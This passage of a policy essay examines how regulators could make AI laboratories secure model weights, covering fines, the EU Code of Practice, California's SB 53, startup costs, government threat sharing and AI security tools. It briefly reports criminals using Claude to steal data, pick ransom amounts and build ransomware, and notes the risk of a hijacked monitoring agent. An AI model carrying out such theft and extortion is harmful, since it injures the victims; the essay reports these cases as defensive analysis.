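Fines might work less well than they appear to. Mitch and colleagues sketch a possible US law with fines from $100,000 for lesser violations, such as reporting an incident late, to $10 million plus a daily penalty for systemic failures. They suggest capping the total at a share of yearly revenue, for instance 2 percent, which would be $400 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. In the same example, the programme left the company $330 million worse off, so it would obey only if it thought its chance of paying the full fine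 was more than 82 percent.

The sketch also lets the regulator halt the training or release of a frontier model until the company fixes critical problems. This is probably a stronger threat, because a halt could delay a company by several months when skipping security had saved it only one.

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, said OpenAI and Anthropic "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Free Press Journal). She led intelligence operations at the NSA, so she knows unusually well what state attackers can do. But a requirement that suits those companies could overwhelm a startup.

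A milder option is to require good security only from companies that sell to the US government. Mitch and colleagues expect this to be less burdensome but to produce weaker security. Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the Department of Defense in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. That is about 0.3 percent of the company's annualized revenue of $65 billion, as reported by the technology newsletter Newcomer in September 2026. Losing such a contract would be a setback, but it would hardly force Anthropic to change how it does research.

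The conditions would also have to cover the systems developers use to build their models. Mitch and colleagues note that US agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services without the developers applying all the required controls to those systems. A thief could therefore steal a model's weights from its developer even if the government's copy were secure.

### What Europe and California require

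The European Union's AI Act already imposes security duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means.

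Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each company names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code does not require any particular RAND level, and mentions RAND's 2024 report only as an example of guidance with which a company may compare its measures. An early sample framework by METR, by contrast, required at least SL3.

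The Code's measures cover several of RAND's levels. Multifactor login, email filters, software updates and 256-bit encryption belong to SL2. Background checks and limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights go beyond SL2, and the Code asks for confidential computing "as appropriate". The Code requires "regular" updates without saying how many days a company may take, so inspectors face the same difficulty as with the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

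The Act presumes a model belongs to the most advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. But they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold, including many far behind the frontier.

The threshold could also miss dangerous models. If algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a developer could match today's threshold model in two years with an eighth of the computing power. A fixed threshold would then cover too many mediocre models and miss some good ones. A later sample framework, METR (2025), addresses part of this problem by calling for protection of a model's weights only if the model is at least as capable as one that anyone can download. This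 rule reflects the argument that some companies have little worth stealing, but it applies only to weights.

The Code eases some requirements for small companies, mostly on paperwork. They may submit less detailed reports and make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside tests of their models. They face the same list of security measures as larger companies, though any company may substitute a measure that achieves the same goal. Easing the paperwork but not the security measures is reasonable, since a powerful model is a target for theft whatever the size of the company that made it.

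California's SB 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with its own framework for managing severe risks. This gives legal force to companies' previously voluntary promises. But because each company writes its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. The requirement also doesn't cover small startups.

An inspector could learn much more than the public can learn from a published framework. At one point, 60 investigators enforced US health-privacy rules that cover more than a million organizations, or over 16,000 for each investigator. If an AI law covered 15 companies, a staff of that size could assign four people to each. Inspecting Google and Microsoft alongside OpenAI and Anthropic would also provide the direct comparison that is now missing.

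### Who can carry the cost

Suppose complying with a law costs any company $2 million a year in audits, documents and legal advice. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, that $2 million equals 13 percent of staff spending at a startup of 50 people, 0.2 percent at a laboratory of 3,000 and less than 0.01 percent at a firm of 100,000. A large firm might welcome such a law because it would hurt new competitors far more.

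Mitch and colleagues report that many small businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, consider the rules for classified information and contractors' cybersecurity a significant barrier to defence work. Some give up defence contracts or never seek them. The government has responded with free advice and training, which is cheaper than lowering the security standard.

Flexible rules don't necessarily help small companies. A rule to "prevent theft of the weights" lets a company choose its methods, but someone has to assess the risks, write a plan and defend it to an inspector. Small health-care providers struggled with such assessments. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that strict, detailed rules were easier to understand and follow, though other interviewees found them too rigid. A startup may therefore be better off with a short list of required measures, while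 OpenAI can afford to design its own.

Mitch and colleagues sketch a US law whose security requirements increase with the computation used to train a model. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10^23 operations would register, meet a basic list of security requirements and certify their own compliance. Those using more than 10^26 would also need defences against state attackers, and would undergo regular audits and government break-in tests. Self-certification worked poorly for defence contractors, so the smallest developers would probably leave gaps in their security. That may be acceptable when their models are worth little, especially if inspectors visit a few of these developers at random.

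Rules can also lapse, as the chemical-site rules did in 2023 when their legal authority expired and the US government lost the power to enforce them. A laboratory that expects the same of an AI law may delay expensive work. A company that has already rebuilt its network keeps most of the benefit even if the law lapses.

### What governments can offer

Governments know things about attackers that companies can't legally find out. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, argued that AI laboratories need classified threat assessments and the government's security expertise. Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Both may be right, but OpenAI and Anthropic can finish SL2 without classified briefings.

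An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical warnings, which companies can often get elsewhere, and too little of the analysis that helps executives make decisions. A report that a particular state is trying to place employees in AI laboratories could change an executive's mind much faster than another list of suspicious internet addresses.

Still, better information would not always be enough. In the invented example, the company put the chance of a serious theft at 10 percent, and the programme removed three-fifths of the risk. A briefing would have to raise the estimate to almost 38 percent before the programme was worth a month's delay to the company. A much smaller increase could justify less burdensome measures.

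Secrecy makes government help harder to use. Staff need security clearances and a special room to read classified reports. Google already handles classified data, while newer laboratories may lack the facilities. A cleared employee may also be unable to tell colleagues why they should stop using a supplier. Mitch and colleagues suggest issuing unclassified summaries that leave out how the government learned of the threat.

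For a startup, the volume of warnings may be a bigger problem than secrecy. If its only security employee received 50 alerts a day and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take more than eight hours. Interviewees also complained that companies must deal with too many agencies. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving AI laboratories a single government contact. They also say officials should first ask companies what information they want, since industry has ignored several earlier information-sharing schemes.

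Governments could also help screen new hires. US agencies already screen some private-sector workers, including in transport, and Mitch and colleagues propose similar help for AI laboratories. Fraudulent hires are a danger to ordinary technology companies too. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used its model Claude to fraudulently obtain remote jobs at US technology firms, according to The Decoder. A startup that hires people it has never met would benefit from government screening, but officials with limited time would probably screen staff at the leading laboratories first.

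The NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA already provide free penetration tests to defence contractors. Extending these to AI startups would save each one the price of a commercial test. A rich laboratory can afford commercial tests, but it needs testers who know how states attack.

Companies have reasons to be wary of this help. A laboratory that admits a breach may face lawsuits, fines or bad publicity, and an agency that tests its defences learns where they are weak. Mitch and colleagues suggest that Congress clarify that existing legal protections for sharing threat information cover AI laboratories. The EU Code similarly states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

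The Code also creates a new target for intruders, because companies must give the AI Office their model reports, including descriptions of their security measures, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Someone who broke into that office could learn about several companies at once. Governments that collect such information therefore need to meet at least the security standard they demand from companies.

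Employees may also object to government screening. A laboratory could lose good foreign researchers who fail a check or don't want to take one. It could reduce that loss by screening only people with access to the weights or the most sensitive research, but only if the laboratory already limits that access. Better internal security would therefore make government help less intrusive.

### What AI tools save

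Two founders told Newcomer in September 2026 that AI had made security cheaper. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said his company uses models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant startup Town, said continuous monitoring used to cost too much but is now worth it.

These claims are encouraging because they concern young companies, which most need cheaper security. But both founders work in AI, and their quoted remarks don't include prices, the number of flaws found or the rate of false alarms. A convincing test would have consultants and AI tools examine the same systems and compare their total cost and the number of serious flaws each found.

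Lower prices for outside services would also save a startup only a small share of its security budget. In the earlier invented budget for SL2, monitoring and a penetration test cost $140,000 of the $775,000 total. If AI cut both costs by 80 percent, the startup would save $112,000, or about 14 percent. If AI also let one security employee do the work of two, the savings would rise to $412,000, more than half the budget.

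AI could plausibly save some of that employee's time. If a model gathered the documents and drafted the review of each new supplier, cutting the human work from three days to one, the backlog in the earlier example would not form. The employee would still have to check that the model had correctly identified what the supplier could access.

Companies also have to check and fix the flaws that AI tools find. If a tool reports 200 possible problems and each takes an hour to check, one person needs five weeks before fixing anything. AI can help with the repairs too, but someone has to make sure they don't break the product. More warnings won't make a company secure if it already ignores those from outside researchers.

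Large firms may gain most from using AI tools for an initial search for flaws. Another founder told Newcomer that many of the flaws these tools help fix are in older systems, which are common at large firms. Their spending could jump during the cleanup and then fall. A startup with little old software has fewer such flaws to find, so continuous monitoring is probably more useful to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have the engineers to build such tools into their own systems. They could also make a lot of money selling the tools, which is a reason to be cautious about their claims of success.

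### What AI tools give attackers

Attackers can use the same models. In a case Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a criminal used Claude to steal data and extort victims, and let it choose which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Another criminal with little technical skill used Claude to build and sell ransomware (The Decoder). The researchers at Hacktron also used Claude when they broke into OpenAI.

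If AI gives an amateur the abilities of a professional, a company at SL1 faces the kind of attacker that SL2 was designed to stop. A company at SL2 may face one person who can do the work of several. The same defences would then protect less than they did in 2024.

Patching shows how this could happen. SL2 gives a company 21 days to fix a published flaw in its production systems. If attackers need two weeks to exploit the flaw, a company that waits until the last day is exposed for one week. Bernhardsson says that attackers can now exploit a flaw within a few hours, which would leave the same company exposed for almost three weeks. It would have to patch much faster to be as safe as before.

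Defenders can give an AI model source code, network plans and logs that outsiders normally lack, and they can search for flaws before releasing a product. But a startup that buys an AI scanner and is slow to fix the flaws it finds could still become more exposed to criminals who use the same scanner every day.

The AI tools also need protection. An intruder who takes control of an agent that monitors a company's code, messages and logs could read all three. If an outside company runs the agent, the startup has another supplier to review. It would be safer to let the agent read only the systems it checks and to require a person's approval before it changes anything, although the agent would then save less time.
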